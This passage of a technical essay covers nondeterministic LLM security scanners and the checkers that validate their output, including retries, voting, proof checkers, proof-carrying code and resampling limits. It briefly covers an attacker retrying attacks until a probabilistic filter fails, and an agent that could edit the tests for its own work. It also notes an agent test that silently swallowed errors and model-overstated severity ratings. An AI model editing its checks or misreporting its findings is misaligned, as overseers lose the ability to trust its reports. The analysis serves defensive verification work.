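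They fitted a *beta-binomial* model to the results. In this model, each pairing of a language model with a flaw has its own detection chance, which is drawn from a range around the predicted value and shared by all runs of that pairing. The range is wider when a number called the concentration, κ, is smaller. The paper puts κ at about 6.8 and calls the excess variation substantial. Buran and Čadek call κ a concentration parameter in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, and the formula that Simecek and colleagues give in HoF-Bench uses it in the same way, so 6.8 is not the factor by which the variance exceeds its usual value.

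With κ = 6.8 and a predicted chance of 0.5, roughly two thirds of the actual chances lie between 0.32 and 0.68. The probability that five runs all miss is

3.4/6.8 × 4.4/7.8 × 5.4/8.8 × 6.4/9.8 × 7.4/10.8 ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7%, which is two and a half times the figure for independent runs. Each fraction is the probability of one more miss after the misses so far. It starts at 50% and rises to 56%, 61%, 65% and 69%, because every miss makes it more likely that this flaw is a hard one for this model. Getting below 1% takes 13 runs instead of 7.

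The same correlation hinders an attacker who keeps repeating one attack. Suppose a filter fails 1% of the time on average, and its failure rate varies between attacks with a concentration of 6.8 (an illustrative figure borrowed from flaw-finding). The probability that at least one of a hundred tries at the same attack succeeds would then be about 17.5%, compared with 63% if the tries were independent.

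Running different models helps more than rerunning one, because different models have trouble with different flaws. In the ICML study, the best model would find an average of 26.7 of the 50 vulnerabilities in one pass. An 80% chance of finding at least 45 would cost $41 by repeating this model alone, but under $1 with a mixture of cheap models. HoF-Bench shows a smaller effect on a different set of flaws. Four passes by the strongest model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities, while one pass by each of the four leading models found 68 on average. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* also concludes that a diversity of models matters more than people expect, after a test in which Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 each succeeded on the tasks where the other failed. Semgrep and AISLE sell competing kinds of scanner, so their agreement makes this conclusion somewhat more credible.

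Asking a model to criticise its own findings works less well than asking a different model to do it. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) observes that a model reviewing its own findings has the same biases that caused the error.

Repeating a check doesn't help if the model has no chance of detecting the flaw. In the Berlin study, all six models missed the flaw in one plugin with all five prompts in all three runs, a total of 90 failures in 90 attempts. In HoF-Bench, every model missed the same 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities, even when given an extra briefing on the code. Nine of those 11 were in C programs.

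The rest of the scanner can also make it miss a vulnerability on every run. Wu and colleagues knew of 21 vulnerabilities in their version of Pillow that its maintainers had since fixed. The deterministic part of the system never listed 14 of them and filtered out another two, so only five reached the model. A typical run reported one of the five, and ten runs together reported four. Repeating the scan was well worth the money for those five vulnerabilities, but it could not find the other 16.

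A product's instructions to its model can have the same effect. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the security-review command built into Claude Code in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*. The command's instructions exclude one class of flaw, text-matching patterns that an attacker can make extremely slow, and tell the model to report two other classes only when it is highly confident. The test applications contained 20 flaws in these three classes. Claude Opus 5 matched 9 of them with the built-in command and 16 with a general audit prompt. Anyone who repeated the built-in command to find the excluded class would have been working against an instruction that stays the same on every run.

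### Pooling the runs or taking a vote

A team that runs a scanner several times still needs to combine the results into one. It can keep every finding that appears in at least one run, or only the findings that appear in most runs.

Pooling catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms. If a single run wrongly objects to a clean change 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, a gate that blocks any change that at least one of five runs objects to will stop 23% of clean changes. Each additional run also finds fewer new places. In the Pillow experiment, the second run added 32 new places on average and the third added 18, and five runs found 86% of what ten did. Wu and colleagues estimate that endless reruns would flag about 302 places, of which ten runs had found about 80%. Nobody has confirmed that all of these places are flawed.

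Taking the majority verdict of several runs usually makes the result more consistent. Suppose a model catches one flaw in 70% of runs and another in 30%. A majority of five runs catches the first flaw 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time. With 25 runs, the figures are 98% and 2%. The results now hardly vary, but the vote almost always misses the second flaw, which a single run would sometimes find. Voting makes no difference for a flaw that the model catches in exactly 50% of runs, because the majority of any odd number of runs also catches it 50% of the time.

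In the June Snyk study, a majority vote among each set-up's five runs would have kept 57 of the 161 findings that were not on the reference list and dropped the other 104, along with any real flaws among them. It would also have kept the report of an SQL injection in the function that never touches a database. Voting removes errors that vary between runs, but not errors that a model makes persistently.

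A single run may already provide some of the information that a vote across runs would. When several of the model's judgements within one Pillow run supported the same finding, that finding appeared in all ten runs 73% of the time, compared with 16% when only one judgement supported it. However, judgements made in the same batch tended to change together, while those in different batches did not. Two objections from one batch are therefore closer to one independent opinion than to two, and Wu and colleagues advise keeping batches small.

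Pooling the runs is better for a search, provided that someone can sort real flaws from false alarms, for example by running the program to see whether it fails. In HoF-Bench, after four passes and a round of automatic filtering, a model left between three and four distinct findings to review for each known vulnerability it had found. A gate has to turn the runs into a decision immediately, without this review, and each way of combining them produces its own kinds of errors.

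### Human reviewers and fixed scanners

Defenders of model-based checkers point out that human reviewers disagree and miss things when tired, yet companies still rely on them. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds a model to a standard that the people it replaces never met, but it is a weaker reply to the retry argument. A person who has rejected a change remembers it and would become suspicious long before the hundredth attempt, whereas a new call to a model doesn't include the earlier attempts unless somebody supplies them.

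People also disagree less when they have something exact to compare with. Two of the researchers in the Berlin study read 360 reports to decide whether each identified the known flaw, and they disagreed in fewer than five cases. They had the public description of the flaw, which a reviewer of new code would not have.

A stronger reply is that fixed scanners miss the same things every time. Tal, Liu and colleagues, who all work for Snyk, collected 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Snyk Code gave identical output in three runs, matching 89 of the vulnerabilities and missing 19. One review by Claude Opus 5 matched 85, including 12 of those 19, so the two together matched 101. The researchers ran each AI set-up only once for the main comparison, so we can't tell from the study which of the 12 a second review would have found again.

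How much a fixed scanner misses depends heavily on who chooses the flaws. AISLE's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code* reports that Snyk Code found 12.1% of the 95 vulnerabilities in HoF-Bench, while the best language model found 68%. AISLE's own AI had discovered all 95, many of them in code that commercial scanners had already checked for years, so the set contains few flaws that a fixed scanner would catch. The same product scored 82% on the set that Snyk's researchers compiled, but neither figure predicts how it would do on a customer's code.

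An attacker who buys the same scanner can find a consistent blind spot in advance, but the vendor can also fix it permanently. The AI reviews in the October study found seven real flaws that were missing from both the researchers' list and Snyk Code's reports. Snyk then changed a rule, and a new scan caught one of the seven. Every later scan will catch that flaw too, as long as the rule and the code stay the same. Rewriting a model's instructions after it misses a flaw usually improves the odds of catching it but doesn't guarantee that every later review will.

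The last reply treats the variation as an advantage. A second run of a model examines different parts of the code, whereas a second run of a fixed scanner on the same code adds nothing. Semgrep concedes this, comparing repeated runs to a team of human testers with different perspectives. Results differ even more between models. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl sorted four models' findings on two applications into 53 categories of flaw, and only two categories appeared in the results of all four. That somewhat exaggerates the differences, because one model reviewed only one of the applications and the categories include unconfirmed findings.

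Wider coverage across runs helps people who are searching for flaws. It doesn't help a team that needs a yes or no before tonight's release, and an attacker needs only one run that misses the flaw. A separate fixed checker could decide which findings to keep, but *OpenCodeReview* notes that program analysis is reliable only for the narrow facts the analyser covers, and that a reviewer's broader objections to code fall outside them.

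## Why can a fixed checker validate output that varies?

A sound checker accepts no wrong proposals, so a language model can propose something different on every run without getting a wrong one accepted. Retrying doesn't help an attacker for the same reason. By contrast, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get past a filter that stops 99% of attempts.

### The argument in symbols

Let x be the task, y a proposal, and R(x, y) the requirement that y must meet. In the factoring example, x is N, y is a pair of whole numbers, and R(x, y) means that both are greater than 1 and their product is N. A sound checker accepts y for x only if R(x, y) holds.

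Let D(y) be the probability that the generator proposes y. The probability of an accepted wrong answer is the sum of D(y) over every y that the checker accepts although R(x, y) is false. Soundness means that no such y exists, so the sum has no terms and the probability is zero for every D.

The proof does not depend on D, so it still holds if the temperature, the server's load or a new version of the model changes D between runs. It also holds if the generator takes earlier rejections into account, or if an attacker who has read the checker's source code chooses each proposal. Ten thousand tries are as safe as one, since each has zero probability of getting an invalid output accepted. A measured accuracy is a much weaker guarantee, because it holds only for proposals like those in the test.

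The guarantee holds only if people use the exact output that the checker accepted. A team that lets a model tidy up code after the check must therefore check the tidied version again. The generator must also be unable to change the checker or the requirement, which is a concern when an agent can edit the tests for its own work.

### How many tries it takes

Variation affects how long it takes to get an acceptable answer. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A generator that is right 2% of the time needs 50 tries on average, and the probability that at least one of 200 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A deterministic generator would do worse here because, if its one answer is wrong, asking again produces the same answer.

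An incomplete checker increases the number of tries needed. If it rejects half of all right answers at random, the chance of success per try falls from 2% to 1%. The chance of succeeding within 200 tries is then only 87%, and it takes 400 tries to bring it back to 98%. If the checker always rejects the only kind of right answer the generator can produce, no number of tries will help.

The formula gives too high a figure for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as it did for repeated scans. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves an average problem from a set of 128 competition mathematics problems 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them, but the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

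With many more samples, at least one answer is right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer is right for only about 43%. For about 55% of the problems, then, the model produces a right answer that a vote fails to select. A perfect checker would find these answers, but a checker without the solution can do little with a bare answer to a mathematics problem. Certificates matter because they give the checker more to work with.

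### From LCF to proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out this division of labour decades before language models, for generators that were people or ordinary programs.

In 1972 Robin Milner developed a proof-checking program called LCF at Stanford. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* recounts that it stored every proof in full, which used up the computer's memory. For its successor at Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep only the theorems and discard the steps, so he needed another way to guarantee that everything labelled a theorem had been proved.

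He made "theorem" a protected type of data. To produce a theorem, a user's program has to start from the axioms and call functions that each apply one rule of logic. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Given "A implies B" and "C", the function returns an error. These few functions are the kernel, and the programming language prevents any other code from creating a theorem.

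Users can therefore write search procedures of any complexity. A procedure may guess, contain bugs or draw random numbers, and the worst it can do is fail to return a theorem. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes this guarantee, which holds for "whatever complex procedures are defined", from the preface to the 1979 book on Edinburgh LCF. A language model that writes proofs is another such procedure.

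The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture relied on a fixed checker to validate work from many contributors. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. According to Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, the mathematician Tom Hales split the main text of his proof into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for a formal proof of each. Around ten contributors succeeded. Hales reran their files in HOL Light, a descendant of LCF, and accepted anything that proved the agreed statement without adding axioms, so he didn't have to judge how skilled the contributors were or how they had found their proofs. The formal proof of the main text came to about 1.3 billion elementary steps.

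Paulson (2022) points out in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that an LCF-style system leaves no certificate behind. A sceptic therefore has to trust its kernel. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began the Automath system in the late 1960s, took a different approach. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a system meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small independent program can check its proofs. The system must be able to supply each proof in full, down to the elementary steps, so that people who distrust it can write their own checker and run it on the stored proof. This can take a lot of storage, since a formal proof may be enormous. Several groups have written such checkers for Lean, which now has independent kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

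*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the idea to untrusted software, so that an operating system could run it safely at full speed. The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system uses the program itself to work out the exact statement that needs proving, then checks that the attached proof proves it.

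*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) developed the method further. Checking the proof requires no cryptography or outside authority. A digital signature would identify the supplier, who might still have made a mistake, whereas the proof concerns the program's behaviour. If someone alters the program in transit, the host rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program is also safe.

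The host must still trust its own proof checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* counts the lines of source code that a person must trust, as a rough measure of the effort needed to understand them. The paper's checker uses no libraries and is small enough for people to examine its machine code.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the same design to AI agents. The model only proposes actions, and a small fixed program allows or blocks each one according to written conditions. A certificate's validity doesn't depend on the model's parameters, its instructions or the random seed. In a test with file operations, the checks blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had inserted and no harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The checks missed the remaining third because the written conditions did not cover them.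 Soundness is always relative to R, so a sound checker can still let these actions pass.

### Checking each result instead of the program

Compilers raise a similar problem, because it is very hard to prove that a large compiler always translates source code into machine code correctly. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed *translation validation*, in which a separate validator compares the source code with the machine code after each run and tries to prove that they behave the same way. Developers can then change the compiler without redoing a proof about it. If the validator can't find a proof, it rejects the translation, which may still be correct.

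A *certifying algorithm* makes this comparison easier by returning a certificate with each answer. Suppose a program reports that the largest whole number dividing both 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both, but they do not rule out a larger common divisor. An extended version of Euclid's ancient method also returns the numbers −3 and 7, for which

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

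Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger. The checker has verified a claim about every possible divisor with a few multiplications, without trusting the program that found the answer. The certificate covers only this pair, so a bug in the program may still affect the next pair, but then the next certificate will fail the check.

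### Why certificates help despite Rice's theorem

No checker can take any program, without a certificate, and always decide correctly whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

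No program can correctly decide whether any given program deletes a file. Suppose a program T could. For any program P, we can write another program, Q, that first runs P in a sealed simulation, where P cannot affect real files, and then deletes a file. Q deletes a file only if P finishes, so we could find out whether P ever finishes by running T on Q. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so T cannot exist.

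Every automatic checker of program behaviour must sometimes accept a bad program, reject a good one or run forever. A sound checker never accepts a bad program, so if it always finishes, it must reject some good ones.

Checking is easier when the output includes a certificate, such as a proof. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain that a program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, even though no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Checking a proof is always possible because the text is finite and the program can test each step against the rules.

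Euclid's method starts with two whole numbers, a and b, and repeatedly replaces them with b and the remainder of a divided by b, until the second number is 0. A short certificate can prove that the method always finishes, which running it on examples can't do. The certificate is the claim that the second number gets smaller at every step and never falls below zero. The checker only has to confirm that a remainder is never negative and is always smaller than the divisor. A whole number can't shrink forever without going below zero, so the method must stop.

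Somebody had to think of looking at the second number. A generator might propose the first number instead, and the checker would reject it because the first number grows when the pair 462 and 1,071 becomes 1,071 and 462. The generator can then try something else.

Rice's theorem still limits the generator, which cannot find a certificate for every safe program. *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, an article from the Automath archive, similarly says that a checking system should handle every correct piece of mathematics people give it, but that nobody expects it to invent proofs. A simple program could in principle find any proof that exists by trying every possible text in order of length, but this would take far too long for all but the shortest proofs. Language models are useful because they can find valid proofs in far fewer attempts.

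### Determinism is neither enough nor necessary

The proof that a sound checker never accepts a wrong answer did not assume that the checker is deterministic. A program that accepts everything is deterministic but provides no protection. The random test of matrix products described earlier is reliable without being deterministic. Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in 1977, and it also works in ordinary arithmetic, as a small example shows.

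Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose a generator proposes a table C with the rows (4, 6) and (11, 11), so the second row is wrong.

The checker draws a column v of zeros and ones. If v is (1, 0), then Bv is (2, 1) and A(Bv) is (4, 10), but Cv is (4, 11), so the checker rejects C. If v is (1, 1), then Bv is (2, 4) and both A(Bv) and Cv are (10, 22), so the checker misses the error in this round. The column (0, 1) also exposes the error, but (0, 0) doesn't, so the checker catches it with two of the four possible columns.

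In ordinary arithmetic too, a wrong table C passes each round with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column k. With the other numbers in v fixed, changing the k-th number from 0 to 1 changes that row's entry in (AB − C)v by d, so the entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices. The probability that a wrong table passes twenty rounds is therefore less than one in a million.

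The check saves a lot of work on large tables. With 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplying A by B takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the check takes at most three million and twenty rounds take at most 60 million.

Making this checker deterministic could make it unreliable. If it always used the column (1, 1), it would compare only the sum of each row. It would accept the wrong C above every time, and anyone who knew the column could construct any number of other wrong tables that pass. The checker must therefore draw v after receiving C, in a way the generator cannot predict.

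The retry argument applies here because the chance of a false accept is small but not zero. An attacker who submits a million wrong tables can expect about one to pass twenty rounds. With little extra computation, the defender can run forty rounds, which reduces the chance that any of the million passes to below one in a million. The rounds are independent because the checker draws a new column each time.

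### When the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers

Most checkers for everyday software, such as test suites, are not perfectly sound and have no bound of this kind. Even a small rate of false accepts can then matter a lot, because a generator that is usually wrong gives the checker many chances to accept a wrong output.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are right, and the checker accepts all of them but also accepts 0.1% of the wrong ones. Of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are right and pass. Of the 99,000 wrong ones, 99 pass. So 99 of the 1,099 accepted outputs, or 9%, are wrong, although the checker makes a mistake on only one wrong output in a thousand. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are right and f the share of wrong ones that pass, the wrong share of accepted outputs is

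(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

The same checker looks very different as the task gets harder:

| Outputs that are right | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Average tries until the first acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 10 |
| 1% | 9% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 |
| 0.01% | 91% | 909 |
| none | 100% | 1,000 |

The last row covers false claims, as when a model is asked to prove something untrue or to find a flaw in code that has none. Any output the checker accepts is then wrong, and the first acceptance comes after 1,000 tries on average. A team that reruns a model until an output passes will therefore eventually get a "proof" of any claim.

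On a given task, more tries make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they cannot raise the share of accepted answers that are right. Iyengar's formula multiplies the chance of acceptance by this share to get the chance of ending up with a right answer. In the example where 1% of answers are right, this chance is 61% after 100 tries and can never exceed 91%.

Checkers based on language models can have much higher error rates. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites one that had 33.6% false accepts and 16.2% false rejects on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. If this means that the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, then at those rates, when only 1% of a generator's answers are right, more than 97% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

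### Research on resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling FLaws*, studies this problem in code. At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed the tests. The paper's central claim is that accuracy can keep improving this way only if the checker is perfect. It counts proof checkers as perfect and test suites as imperfect.

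The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with a few tests each. Extended versions of both collections have many more tests, which served as the standard of correctness. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also turned fractions into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

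Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. GPT-4o, then a leading model, was right more often on its first try than several other models were when their programs passed the tests, so those models could not have matched it with any number of tries.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of tries, even though each try on a task has the same chances as the one before. This is again because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half, and the checker accepts 0.1% of wrong answers. About 2% of the answers accepted on the first try are wrong. By the fiftieth try, the model has solved nearly all the tasks it can solve, and about 64% of the answers accepted on that try are wrong.

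Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. They note that the penalty may be very high in security work, because a bug can become an exploitable vulnerability. Five is not a general rule, because the best limit depends on the model and the tests, and the models they tested are now obsolete.

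Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) confirmed the pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, they grouped problems by how many tries a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then asked human experts to re-examine a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of the answers wrong when the model had needed two tries, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. For the hardest group, two language models judged only 24% and 13% of the answers wrong, so they missed many of the errors that the experts found.

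Better checkers can still make resampling worthwhile. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate many answers and check them itself. Its reasoning performance kept improving as they used more computing, and it surpassed OpenAI's newer o1-Preview. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of such methods on a given problem depends on the checker's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the checker becomes more lenient. The limit that Stroebl and colleagues found therefore depends on the checker, and one that accepts fewer wrong answers raises it.

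A stricter checker isn't always better. Iyengar examined a coding agent in which a language model had to approve each proposed repair. When the agent had only one attempt per problem, the approval step reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct repairs. Strictness became useful when there were several attempts to choose from. For a security team, fewer wrong repairs may still be worth a lower success rate.

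Running an imperfect checker several times doesn't reduce its errors the way extra rounds of Freivalds' test do. In Iyengar's study of eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A team can find out whether voting will help only by testing the judges on answers known to be right or wrong.

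Such a test also goes out of date when the generator changes. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that accepted programs from weaker models are more often wrong, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. But a strong model's errors are harder for a fixed set of tests to catch, so a team that replaces its generator has to measure the checker's false accepts again.

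## How is a vulnerability reported by a model confirmed?

One input that makes a program fail proves that the program has a flaw, but proving that it has none requires ruling out a failure on every possible input. A program that reads only 16 bytes has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

A long history of harmless runs is weak evidence that a program has no vulnerability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, that fuzzers and human reviewers missed for 16 years. The flaw is triggered only when a video frame has thousands of times more pieces than a real one. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, found it. In February 2026, Carlini,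 Lucas and colleagues described a flaw in a GIF library that tests could miss even if they executed every line and branch of the code, because only a particular sequence of operations triggers it.

Search tools also miss flaws that other tools find. Google regularly runs two such tools on V8, the part of its Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. In six months, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45, with an overlap of 25%. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, thinks this figure is too low. Separate experiments found an overlap of about 60%, but even then each tool misses many flaws that the other can find. Showing that no failing input exists requires a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such proofs for security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

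### How a run confirms a crash

The certificate for a memory error consists of the failing input, the exact version of the program, and instructions for building and running it. Anthropic's researchers build the program with AddressSanitizer, which adds a check before each read and write. AddressSanitizer keeps a map of the bytes that the program may use and leaves forbidden gaps between blocks of memory. If a program reserves ten bytes and an input makes it write far enough past the end to reach a gap, the program stops and prints where in the code the write happened. Without the sanitizer, the same write might silently damage other data while the program kept running.

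The sanitizer does not detect a write that jumps over the gap into another permitted block. It is therefore an incomplete checker of the claim "this input causes a memory error", though it is sound for practical purposes.

In Anthropic's pipeline, the program and its source code sit in an isolated container with no internet access. The model first ranks the source files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then each take a different file, starting with the highest ranked. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats this as needed. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a failing input and the steps to reproduce the failure. For a memory error, running the program under the sanitizer then shows whether the flaw is real. The researchers concentrated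 on memory errors because they can be checked this way, whereas logic errors leave the program running and are harder to validate.

This arrangement works even when the generator varies between runs and usually finds nothing. Carlini and colleagues ran the system a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

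An agent may change its copy of a program while investigating, for example by adding debugging code, so somebody should test the input again on an unmodified copy. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, did this for their first finding in the Firefox browser. One researcher reproduced it on the latest release in a separate virtual machine, and two others then confirmed it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, soon encouraged them to send all their crashing inputs in bulk without this human check. Each of the 112 reports they sent described a real bug. Mozilla's engineers said they trusted the reports because they included minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations and proposed fixes.

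*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a similar experience with radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs that pancake maintains. Anthropic's scanner produced 372 reports with failing inputs and sanitizer logs, so pancake could test them all, and found no false positives. The project had used fuzzing and sanitizers for years, and pancake had already fixed everything an OpenAI scanner found earlier in 2026.

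Replay is less reliable for programs with several threads, whose timing changes from run to run. Suppose an input crashes such a program once in fifty runs. One recorded crash proves the flaw exists, but a maintainer who reruns the input five times has a 90% chance of seeing no crash.

### What a confirmed crash leaves open

The 112 Firefox reports yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. A crash is a security problem only if an attacker can gain something by causing it, and the sanitizer doesn't test for that. Anthropic's pipeline therefore passes each report to another copy of the model to confirm that the flaw is real and interesting. Because this step also relies on a model's judgement, human reviewers check the most severe findings before anyone sends them to a maintainer.

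Models report vulnerabilities faster than people can check them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, from September 2026, describes a review of the published figures carried out by Echo, a software supply chain company. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had examined 1,900 of them and judged 1,726, or 90.8%, to be real. Nobody outside Anthropic had examined the other 21,119. Anthropic's own staff had confirmed some further findings by hand, so the article's title slightly overstates how much was unchecked.

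Echo warns that the 1,900 candidates were probably not a random sample, so the 90.8% may apply only to the most promising ones. Based on the counts alone, anywhere from 7.5% to 99% of the whole collection could be real. A computer can quickly rerun any candidate that includes a crashing input, so the shortage of reviewers matters most for the other candidates and for judging severity.

The model's severity ratings were unreliable. Twenty-seven of the flaws had entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Echo compared the model's ratings with those of independent scorers and the maintainers. The ratings differed for 14 of the 27, and the model had overstated 13 of those. It had called eight flaws critical, and only one kept that rating. One of the other seven was in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running jobs. The maintainers rated that flaw low because an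 attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model that reads only the source code can't easily tell who holds such credentials or how customers set up the software.

In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported much better agreement. Their contractors gave the same rating as the model for 89% of 198 reports, and a rating within one level for 98%. The two comparisons covered different vulnerabilities, and neither set was a random sample. The maintainers' ratings are probably the better guide to actual risk, since maintainers know how people use their software, although some may be tempted to play down its vulnerabilities.

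A real bug may also be unimportant. Keles (2026) filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and then wondered, in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, whether cases that billions of people had never encountered mattered. This doubt is reasonable for ordinary bugs but less so for vulnerabilities, because attackers deliberately look for inputs that ordinary users never produce.

A failing input also does not show how to repair the program, because a maintainer has to know what the program should have done instead. The 372 radare2 reports came with proposed patches, but these often removed the symptom without fixing the cause, or left similar bugs in nearby code.

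### Testing rules that a model has guessed

A sanitizer enforces a rule that applies to every program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) calls such rules universal properties and contrasts them with rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can vote only once". General-purpose tools can't include each program's specific rules, so someone has to supply them.

In *property-based testing*, a developer writes a rule as a short test, and a fixed program called a test runner generates many inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. For a function that sorts numbers, the rule might be that no number in the result is larger than the next one. If the runner finds a list whose sorted result breaks this rule, that list is a certificate that the function is wrong.

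In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had a language model write the rules. Their agent reads a function's code, name and documentation, looks at how other code uses it, and guesses what should always be true of its results. It then writes a test for Hypothesis, a test runner for Python, and runs it. If the test fails, the agent checks whether the function or the test is at fault. It also reviews tests that pass. In one run, it had written a test that caught and ignored every error. After it removed that part, the test failed and exposed a real bug.

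The agent produced 984 reports on more than 100 popular Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and found that 56% described valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. They selected the 50 by hand, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the 56%. They then had a model score every report out of 15. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were also worth reporting.

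A counterexample shows only that the function breaks the rule in the test, and the rule may be wrong. Hypothesis correctly found counterexamples to two of the agent's rules. The first rule, that random samples from the Wald distribution are positive, was right. NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, sometimes returned negative ones, and its maintainers accepted a fix. The second rule was that a function that computes the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. For some years it did not, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function was using the older Julian calendar.

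A rule can also be too weak. A function that returned an empty list for every input would satisfy the sorting rule above, since an empty list contains no number larger than the next. The rule should also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input.

For many algorithms, a tester can compare the program's answers with those of a slower, simpler version that is easier to get right. Testers call such a source of right answers an *oracle*. In *Finding Bugs*, the programmer matklad (2026) discusses an old version of a text-search library that, for one pattern, returned "b" when the right answer was the whole text, "zabb". Nothing crashed, so a fuzzer without an oracle could not detect the error. In matklad's view, anyone who designs a reliable system has a duty to make sure it has an oracle.

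### Flaws that cause no crash

A *logic bug* is a flaw in which software breaks a rule, often unwritten, about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compared four ways of using a language model to find such bugs. The researchers collected 21 known bugs from the database SQLite, an image library and two compression programs (Pogorelec, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026). They gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code as it was before each bug was fixed. In the blind trials the model had only this code, and in the informed trials it also had the rule that the code broke.

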